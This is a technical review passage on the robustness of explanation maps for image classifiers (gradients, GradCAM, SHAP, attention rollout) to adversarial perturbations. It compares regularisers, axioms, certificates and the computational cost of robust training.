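This is an extra benefit of smoothness, but it doesn't show that a direct attack on Integrated Gradients would fail. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks generally don't transfer between explanation methods, apart from some transfer within a family of methods or when the attacker designs the attack to transfer. A SHAP map may therefore survive an attack on the gradient only because the attack didn't target SHAP.

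### Why attention maps behave differently

Softmax attention gives each piece of the input a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i \ln a_i .$$

With $T$ pieces, the entropy is $\ln T$ if all the weights are equal and 0 if one piece has all the weight.

Proposition 2 of Mehrpanah and colleagues connects entropy with robustness. Let $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ be the lowest entropy that a layer's attention can reach. Every map the layer can produce, with or without an attack, then belongs to the set

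$$S = \{A : \mathrm{Ent}_{\min} \le \mathrm{Ent}(A) \le \ln T\}.$$

No attack can change the attention by more than the largest distance between two members of $S$. Raising $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ only removes members, so this distance can't grow. At $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min} = \ln T$, only the uniform map remains, so the distance is zero.

For example, suppose the input has two pieces. If the entropy must be at least 0.50, each attention weight lies between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the attention can move at most a distance of 0.85, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). If the entropy must be at least 0.67, the weights lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the largest possible distance is 0.28.

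A large learning rate lowers input curvature, but it can also let an attacker alter the attention more. It tends to enlarge the weights that produce the attention scores, and larger scores make the softmax output more uneven. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 3 and 0 give 0.95 and 0.05. In ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNette, the average attention entropy was about 5.3 in every layer at a learning rate of 0.001, but between 4.0 and 4.9 at 0.45.

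The proposition limits only the largest conceivable change in attention. For example, a layer that assigned weights of 0.95 and 0.05 to every image would have low entropy and perfectly stable attention. The proof also doesn't cover how far a small change to the image can move the attention within $S$. The result therefore explains why gains for gradients need not carry over, but it doesn't show that they can't.

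### Testing attention without the softmax

To test this explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with kernel attention, which applies a function (here GELU) to the queries and keys, the vectors whose products give the attention scores. It then multiplies the results without making the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured five kinds of attention map. "Flow", like Rollout, traces attention through the layers, and the last column combines attention with gradients. Each cell again gives the sensitivity with the small learning rate, then with the large one.

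| Attention and data | Last layer | Mean of layers | Rollout | Flow | Attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ImageNette | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Softmax, STL10 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| Softmax, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.85 |
| Kernel, ImageNette | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 1.01 |
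| Kernel, STL10 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 1.22 |
| Kernel, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 1.14 → 1.22 |

The ImageNette results fit the theory fairly well. The large learning rate nearly tripled the sensitivity of Rollout maps with softmax attention and reduced it with kernel attention. But the kernel model's maps were much more sensitive to begin with, and even after the improvement they were less stable than those of the softmax model with the small learning rate (0.17 compared with 0.12). Stable attention maps alone would therefore have been little reason to switch to kernel attention.

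Results on the smaller datasets fit this pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, three of the five softmax maps became more stable, which contradicts the claim by Mehrpanah and colleagues that removing the normalisation is necessary for this improvement. On STL10, kernel attention made Rollout about five times as sensitive at the large learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the STL10 results to a lack of training data.

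Measured entropy doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 improvement either. It averaged 4.1588 at both learning rates, almost exactly the maximum. Proposition 2 is about the lowest entropy a layer can reach, and an average over test images can be very different from that minimum.

Adversarial training carried over more consistently. With softmax attention, it reduced Rollout's sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.10 on ImageNette, from 0.41 to 0.35 on STL10 and from 0.70 to 0.54 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, however, the average entropy was 5.27, the highest possible value to two decimal places. The attention there was stable but explained hardly anything, because it weighted every patch almost equally.

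Kernel attention improved robustness only with GELU, and nobody has explained why. A model that switches to it also can't reuse weights from softmax training. Mehrpanah and colleagues present it as a check on their theory, not a finished defence. They attacked attention maps with 50 larger steps and gradient maps with 10 smaller ones, so the sensitivities of the two families aren't comparable.

### The same explanation method on different architectures

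A regulariser that works on a convolutional network may not work on a transformer, even with the same explanation method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight publicly available pretrained models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and measured how much each map changed under small perturbations. The table gives some of the results, and lower values mean more stable maps. Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention without the softmax. GradCAM++ is a variant of GradCAM, and RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the model's outputs.

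| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

GradCAM was much steadier than the input gradient on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but less steady on EfficientViT-B2. One reason for such reversals is that GradCAM depends on different parts of the model in each architecture. In ResNet-50, GradCAM's weights for a logit are fixed, but in ViT-B/16 the class score passes through softmax attention, so the weights can change with the input, as the activations do. Hahnemann and colleagues tested their GradCAM defences only on a small ResNet, which lacks this extra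 source of instability.

GradCAM++ has a problem that regularisation may not fix. It weights each position by a ratio of second and third derivatives whose denominator can be close to zero. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/16 test on 100 images, the median sensitivity was 2.0 but the largest was 523. Multiplying the model's output by 0.1 would shrink all the derivatives but leave the ratio unchanged.

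The most stable methods weren't the most informative. Attention Rollout spread its scores almost evenly over the image, and RISE spread them even more evenly. Attention Rollout's highest-scored pixel fell within the box around the object only slightly more often than a random pixel would.

These results don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in size. The test used only three perturbations per image, without searching for the worst one, and included none of the regularisers. But it does show that a defence needs testing on each combination of model and explanation method that people intend to use.

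### Methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME and similar methods compare the model's outputs with different features removed, so their stability depends on how fast the output changes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a bound from the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest rate at which its output can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

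Suppose the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values. Changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ then affects only the features that remain, so the output for any group of features changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. A Shapley value averages differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most twice that amount. For a map $\phi$ with $d$ features, this gives

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

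The same limit holds for occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and for Banzhaf values, which weight all groups of features equally. The factor for RISE is $\sqrt{d}$ because RISE averages single outputs rather than differences between outputs. LIME has no general factor because its result depends on how the user weights the samples and fits the linear model.

The earlier two-neuron network is an example where curvature matters little for Shapley values. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{softplus}(2x_i) - \mathrm{softplus}(0)$.

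| | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values at $a$ | (0.143, −0.057) | (0.105, −0.095) |
| Shapley values at $b$ | (−0.057, 0.143) | (−0.095, 0.105) |
| Length of the change | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Angle between the maps | 133° | 174° |
| Limit from the Lipschitz constant | 2.26 | 2.26 |

Smoothing the network reduced the angle between the gradients from 75 to 11 degrees, but it did not reduce the change in the Shapley values. After smoothing, the Shapley maps pointed in more nearly opposite directions. Both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 2.83, so they have the same bound on the change in Shapley values, which is eight times the actual change.

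Regularisers that reduce the slope should therefore help these methods more than those that reduce only curvature. Candidates include weight decay, gradient penalties and adversarial training. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, gradient penalties and adversarial training reduced the size of the loss gradient, but training a low-curvature network did not. This is only indirect evidence, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, not an average over images.

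The bound also depends on how the method removes features. SHAP can replace missing features with values that are likely given the features that remain. A small change to the input then also changes the replacements, and the bound's factor $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute output, which is 1 for a probability, and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes as the remaining features change. For two normally distributed features with variance 1, the added term $2BM$ is at most 1.15 if their correlation is 0.5 and at most about 10 if it is 0.99. $M$ depends on the data, so changing how the model is trained cannot reduce it.

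Lin and colleagues tested weight decay on a tabular wine dataset with 11 features and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, where they treated square image patches as features. Stronger weight decay made Shapley values steadier on all four datasets, and the other removal methods they tested showed similar trends. Accuracy changed little except on ImageNette, where strong weight decay could reduce it.

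On the wine data and MNIST, the trend also appeared in Pearson and Spearman correlations, which ignore overall scale, so it can't be explained only by weight decay shrinking all the scores. The perturbations were random, so the tests don't measure robustness to adversarial ones. Plumb and colleagues, however, found that penalties on the weights made no significant difference to LIME, so the benefit may depend on the data and settings.

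Training can also prepare the model for having parts of the input removed. The method in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) alternates between two steps. The first searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction when other content replaces the rest. The second trains the model to give the same output with and without the replacement, while keeping it close to the original model. For a picture of a camel, the model should learn to give the same output when the sky is replaced. This targets the faithfulness of the explanation, and a model trained this way could still give unstable maps under small changes to the camel.

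### Proving robustness from axioms

Noppel and Wressnegger propose that researchers prove robustness from general axioms and then check which explanation methods satisfy them, which would avoid a separate proof for every method. Candidate axioms include completeness, which requires the scores to add up to a difference in the model's output, and implementation invariance, which requires two models with identical outputs to receive identical explanations. They note that researchers currently publish many methods without stating which axioms they satisfy.

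Lin and colleagues show that a single robustness guarantee can cover a class of explanation methods. The guarantee applies to any method that computes its scores as a weighted sum of outputs and satisfies an axiom called boundedness, which requires a feature's score to lie between its smallest and largest contribution to any group of features. All these methods have the same factor of $2\sqrt{d}$, and the guarantee would cover a new method of this kind without a new proof.

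Completeness alone does not guarantee that robustness carries over, because it fixes the total of the scores but not how they are divided. If we take any complete method, add a number $c(x)$ to the first feature's score and subtract it from the second's, the total is unchanged. The new method is therefore also complete, but its map is as unstable as $c(x)$. Implementation invariance doesn't help either, because it compares two models on the same input, while robustness concerns how one model's explanation changes between inputs.

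Noppel and Wressnegger link completeness to the theorem that the total change along a path equals the sum of the small changes. Their equation applies this theorem to the explanation map itself, so it holds for any smooth map, whether or not the scores add up to the prediction. That smoothness has to come from the model or the explanation method.

Completeness does have an effect when combined with boundedness. Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly each method can amplify changes in the model's outputs, over all groups of features together. For methods that satisfy both axioms, the amplification factor is at most about 2 for any number of features. If symmetry replaces completeness, so that features with equal contributions must receive equal scores, the factor can reach $\sqrt{d+1}$ for $d$ features, or about 8 when $d = 64$. Completeness also rules out the Banzhaf value, the steadiest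 method in the symmetric class.

Some axioms are incompatible with robustness. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for certain models, no robust (that is, continuous) explanation can always point people towards a change that would improve their outcome. An axiomatic approach therefore has to start with the purpose of the explanation.

Axioms also can't replace regularisation, because the bound for SHAP still contains the model's Lipschitz constant and the bound for gradients contains its curvature. A regulariser for both families would have to control both quantities, relative to the size of the scores.

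### Tables and language models

The most direct evidence on LIME and SHAP comes from tabular data, in the tests of ExpO and weight decay and in the retraining study by Meyer and colleagues. R2ET's tabular experiments included a deliberate attack, but only on gradients. The most obvious missing test is an attack on SHAP or LIME explanations of the same regularised models, and using tables with few features would keep the computation manageable.

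None of these regularisation experiments used a language model, and their results may not carry over to one. Every pixel in an image can change slightly, but the smallest change to a text usually replaces or removes a whole word or part of one. The model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and the path between two vectors passes through points that correspond to no word. Curvature along that path can still be low, but the vectors may be too far apart for the bound to be useful.

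Text also varies in length, whereas Proposition 2 assumes a fixed number of input pieces. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the length can vary. Testing on language models would require defining which edits preserve the meaning, then searching them for the one that changes the explanation most.

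## What robust training costs and how to reduce it

The second part of Noppel and Wressnegger's question is how to reduce the computation that robust training needs. Most of that computation goes into searching for harmful perturbations and differentiating through the explanation.

### Counting the passes in one training step

A forward pass computes the model's output layer by layer, and a backward pass computes derivatives in the opposite direction. Here, a sweep means one pass through all the layers in either direction. A plain training step takes two sweeps, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute its gradient with respect to the weights.

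A penalty on the input gradient takes about four. The gradient already results from a forward and a backward sweep, so to find out how the weights affect it, the program has to go back through both. The model $f(x) = w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$, for example, has the input gradient $w_2w_1\sigma'(w_1x)$. The derivative of this gradient with respect to $w_1$ is

$$w_2\,\sigma'(w_1x) + w_2w_1x\,\sigma''(w_1x).$$

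The first term arises because the backward sweep multiplies by $w_1$, and the second because $w_1$ determines the activation function's input in the forward sweep.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) counts the large matrix operations in one training step for a network with $L$ layers. A step takes $2L-1$ operations with no penalty, $4L-1$ with a penalty on the loss gradient, and $5L-2$ with a penalty on another gradient, such as that of a class score. For 20 layers, these come to 39, 79 and 98. Each further derivative roughly doubles the count, so a Hessian penalty with one random vector takes about $8L$ operations.

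Ordinary adversarial training with $K$ search steps takes $2(K+1)$ passes through the network, because each search step and the weight update need one forward and one backward pass. Explanation-aware adversarial training on input gradients takes about $4(K+1)$, because both the search and the update differentiate the attribution map. GradCAM needs less computation, since its gradient only has to reach the last convolutional layer. In ResNet20, that layer is so near the output that the total stays close to $2(K+1)$.

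| Training | Sweeps per update | Relative to plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, at any learning rate | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary adversarial, 1 step | 4 | 2 |
| Hessian penalty, 1 random vector | 8 | 4 |
| Ordinary adversarial, 7 steps | 16 | 8 |
| Explanation-aware, GradCAM, 200 steps | about 400 | about 200 |
| Explanation-aware, input gradient, 200 steps | about 800 | about 400 |
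| RAR on MNIST | about 1,800 | about 900 |

RAR comes last because computing its Integrated Gradients takes 450 gradients per image (400 in the search and 50 in the update), and the program differentiates each one again.

### Memory, and what the counts leave out

In plain training, the program stores each layer's activations during the forward sweep and frees them as the backward sweep uses them. With a penalty on the gradient, it has to keep these activations and the intermediate results of the first backward sweep until it has differentiated through both sweeps. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) states that multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes no more than twice the memory and typically five times the time of computing a gradient. A longer search takes more time but hardly any more memory, since each step can discard the previous step's results.

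Joo and colleagues measured both on ResNet-18. The figures are multiples of plain training.

| Training | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-10: memory | ImageNet-100: time | ImageNet-100: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX, third step only | 2.2 | 3.2 | – | – |
| CRC | 4.1 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Hessian penalty | 9.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| ART | 26.5 | 6.7 | – | – |

Training with the Hessian penalty took two to three times as long as estimated from the sweep count. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that their explicit gradient penalty made training about four times slower, compared with an estimated factor of two. The estimates are too low because the count includes only the large matrix operations, and second derivatives add many smaller ones. The count is therefore more useful for comparing search lengths than for predicting training time.

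Changing the order of differentiation saves memory without changing the penalty. Let $D$ be the penalty on the map $h = \nabla_x f$, and let $v$ be the derivative of $D$ with respect to $h$ at the current map. With $v$ held fixed,

$$\nabla_\theta D = \nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot \nabla_x f(x)\big) = \frac{d}{dt}\,\nabla_\theta f(x + tv)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves along $v$. A program can compute it in forward mode, which carries a rate of change along with every value, instead of adding another backward pass. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends this order for Hessian-vector products because it takes similar time and uses slightly less memory.

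*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) reports much larger reductions from combining the two modes, of up to 90–95 per cent in active memory and 25 per cent in running time. Its experiments are on meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn and training also differentiates through gradients. Explanation penalties have a similar structure and may benefit too, but the reductions could be smaller because their computation is less deeply nested.

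### From seconds per epoch to total time

Hahnemann and colleagues timed one epoch of each defence on a computer with two RTX 3090 Ti graphics cards, using 200 search steps for the explanation-aware methods. The last column shows each time multiplied by the number of epochs. The explanation-aware methods have two totals because the paper gives conflicting epoch counts.

| Defence | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total |
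|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 91 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| MART | 95 | 10 | 16 minutes |
| TRADES | 96 | 10 | 16 minutes |
| CRC | 120 | 200 | 6.7 hours |
| X-TRADES | 589 | 6 or 10 | 59 or 98 minutes |
| X-MART | 606 | 6 or 10 | 61 or 101 minutes |
| X-PGD-AT | 607 | 6 or 10 | 61 or 101 minutes |
| RAR | 612 | 6 or 10 | 61 or 102 minutes |
| ATEX | 757 | 200 | 42 hours |

CRC takes slightly longer per epoch than ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT), but its full run takes about 26 times as long as PGD-AT's and four to seven times as long as those of the explanation-aware methods. CRC runs for 200 epochs because its original settings did, and Hahnemann and colleagues did not test shorter runs. Ten epochs of CRC would take 20 minutes.

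ATEX is the slowest by either measure, partly because its sample generation could not run on both graphics cards at once. Even if each epoch took half as long, training would take 21 hours. Joo and colleagues found ATEX faster than CRC, but they timed only one of ATEX's steps.

Including tuning time changes the order of the methods again. At the measured speed, the tuning trials for each attack goal would take about 15 hours for X-PGD-AT and RAR and about 30 hours for X-TRADES and X-MART. A defender who has to tune an explanation-aware method from scratch may therefore spend longer on it than on a full CRC run with published settings.

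The sixfold gap per epoch between ordinary and explanation-aware training is also smaller than expected from the sweep counts. With GradCAM, 200 search steps should take about 25 times as many sweeps as seven steps. The gap is probably smaller because the ordinary methods used much smaller batches, which leave a graphics card partly idle when the network is as small as ResNet20. With equal batch sizes, the gap could be much wider.

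The whole study took about 16,320 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 38 hours for each of its 435 trained models. Most of that time went to retuning the attack against each model rather than to training, so a thorough test can take far more computation than the defence itself.

### Doing less work during training

**Fewer search steps.** Timings in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) confirm that training time depends largely on the number of search steps. The paper's method trains input gradients to match reference gradients, without an attack. On CIFAR-10 it ran 2.13 times as fast as adversarial training with seven steps and 6.14 times as fast as with 20. Adversarial training with 20 steps therefore took 2.9 times as long as with seven, close to the 2.6 expected from the number of sweeps.

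Cutting an explanation-aware search from 200 steps to 20 would remove about 90 per cent of the sweeps. But attacks on GradCAM maps needed at least 200 steps to converge, so the model would train on perturbations well short of the worst case. That might matter less than it seems, since ordinary adversarial training used only seven steps and still protected the map against 500-step attacks. Hahnemann and colleagues used 200 steps throughout training, so we can't tell from their results whether a shorter search would be enough.

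**Cheaper explanations.** Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address the expense of Integrated Gradients, which usually takes 20 to 300 gradients per map. They cite work in which training with it took up to 30 times as long as standard training. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over random baselines $x'$ from the training data and random points $\alpha$ along the path:

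$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

During training, Erion and colleagues draw a single baseline and a single point for each image, which adds only one gradient call per step. The errors of these one-sample estimates tend to average out over many steps, but not completely. For example, if the true difference between two pixels' scores is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a penalty on the absolute difference averages 1 instead of 0, so training also penalises variation between samples. They tested the predictions under random noise but did not attack the attribution maps.

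**Applying the penalty less often.** *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses a penalty to constrain which image regions a model relies on, but applies it only at every tenth step. Each epoch still took 10.9 times as long as plain fine-tuning for one model and 4.4 times as long for another, so a step with the penalty must have taken about 100 and 35 times as long as a plain one, respectively. Skipping steps saves a lot of time when the penalty is this slow to compute, but the penalty then acts on only a tenth of the batches.

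**Fine-tuning.** In the study by Hahnemann and colleagues, 10 epochs of PGD-AT fine-tuning took 15 minutes, while running PGD-AT for the 200 epochs used to train the original models would have taken about five hours. However, fine-tuning requires a trained model and may leave more of that model's fragile features in place than training from scratch would.

CRC uses random perturbations instead of searching for the worst one, but it still takes four to five times as long as plain training because it differentiates through a gradient. It also doesn't protect against the worst case.

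Using a large learning rate alone adds no computation to a training step, but finding the right rate takes several complete training runs. The evidence that it offers protection comes only from tests against weak attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training is the best-supported economy for GradCAM, since it avoids differentiating through the map altogether, though it still lowers clean accuracy.

### Moving the work to the moment of explanation

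A defender can also leave the model unchanged and average the explanations of many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Joo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad resisted their attack, which they attribute to its noise covering a much larger region than the attacker's perturbation. The underlying model still matters, because Mehrpanah and colleagues found in 2026 that a map's sensitivity after smoothing usually correlated with its sensitivity before. Averaging also makes the map less faithful to the original model.

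Averaging can also provide a guarantee, known as a randomised-smoothing certificate. Suppose each map's scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be the average map over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions still overlap. Only the part that doesn't overlap can change the average, so every score satisfies

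$$|\hat h_i(x') - \hat h_i(x)| \;\le\; 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change a score by at most 0.16.

This argument assumes nothing about curvature or how the explanation method works. It holds for GradCAM, LIME and SHAP, and even when the predicted class changes, provided the scores stay between 0 and 1. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* uses uniform noise instead and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the maps.

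The Gaussian guarantee is too weak for the attacks that Hahnemann and colleagues used, which can move an image by a distance of up to 1.7. At that distance, the limit with $\sigma = 0.25$ is almost 1, which rules out almost nothing. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 lowers the limit only to about 0.6, and noise that strong would obscure the image.

A certificate also takes many more samples than SmoothGrad's usual 50, because the guarantee applies to the exact average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating all 3,072 scores of a CIFAR-10 image to within 0.05 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes

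$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \cdot 3072 / 0.001)}{2 \cdot 0.05^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

noisy copies. With LIME at its default settings, one certified map would take more than six million forward passes.

### When retraining becomes cheaper

Retraining is a one-off expense, while averaging adds to every explanation. Suppose retraining uses $m$ images for $E$ epochs, with the work of $p$ plain training steps per image. If averaging uses $n$ noisy copies and each copy's map takes about as much work as a plain step on one image, the two options break even after

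$$N = \frac{m\,E\,p}{n - 1}$$

explanations. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model makes both options more expensive. For PGD-AT with 40,000 images, 10 epochs and $p = 8$, retraining takes 3.2 million steps' worth of work. Against SmoothGrad with 50 copies, it pays for itself after about 65,000 explanations.

The table applies the formula to other defences, using the sweep counts for adversarial training and the measured factor of 4.1 for CRC.

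| Retraining | Work, in millions of plain steps | Break-even, 50 copies | Break-even, 3,100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 10 epochs | 3.2 | 65,000 | 1,000 |
| CRC, 200 epochs | 33 | 670,000 | 11,000 |
| Explanation-aware, GradCAM, 6 epochs | 48 | 980,000 | 16,000 |
| Explanation-aware, GradCAM, 10 epochs | 80 | 1,600,000 | 26,000 |

A hospital that explains 100 scans a day would need almost two years to reach the break-even point of 65,000 explanations, and it might replace the model before then, which would restart the count. Tuning the defence raises the break-even point, and so does using a method like GradCAM, whose maps take less computation than a full training step.

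The more gradients an explanation method needs, the sooner retraining the model takes less computation than averaging its explanations. If one Integrated Gradients map takes between 20 and 300 gradients, averaging 50 of them adds between 980 and 14,700 gradients per explanation. PGD-AT then breaks even after 3,300 explanations at 20 gradients per map, or 220 explanations at 300 gradients per map.

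These figures compare only computation. Averaging need not keep a user waiting 50 times as long, because a graphics card can process the noisy copies together if they fit in its memory. Hahnemann and colleagues did not test averaging against their attacks, so it may not protect GradCAM maps as well as retraining does. Averaging preserves the model's clean accuracy but leaves its predictions open to attack.
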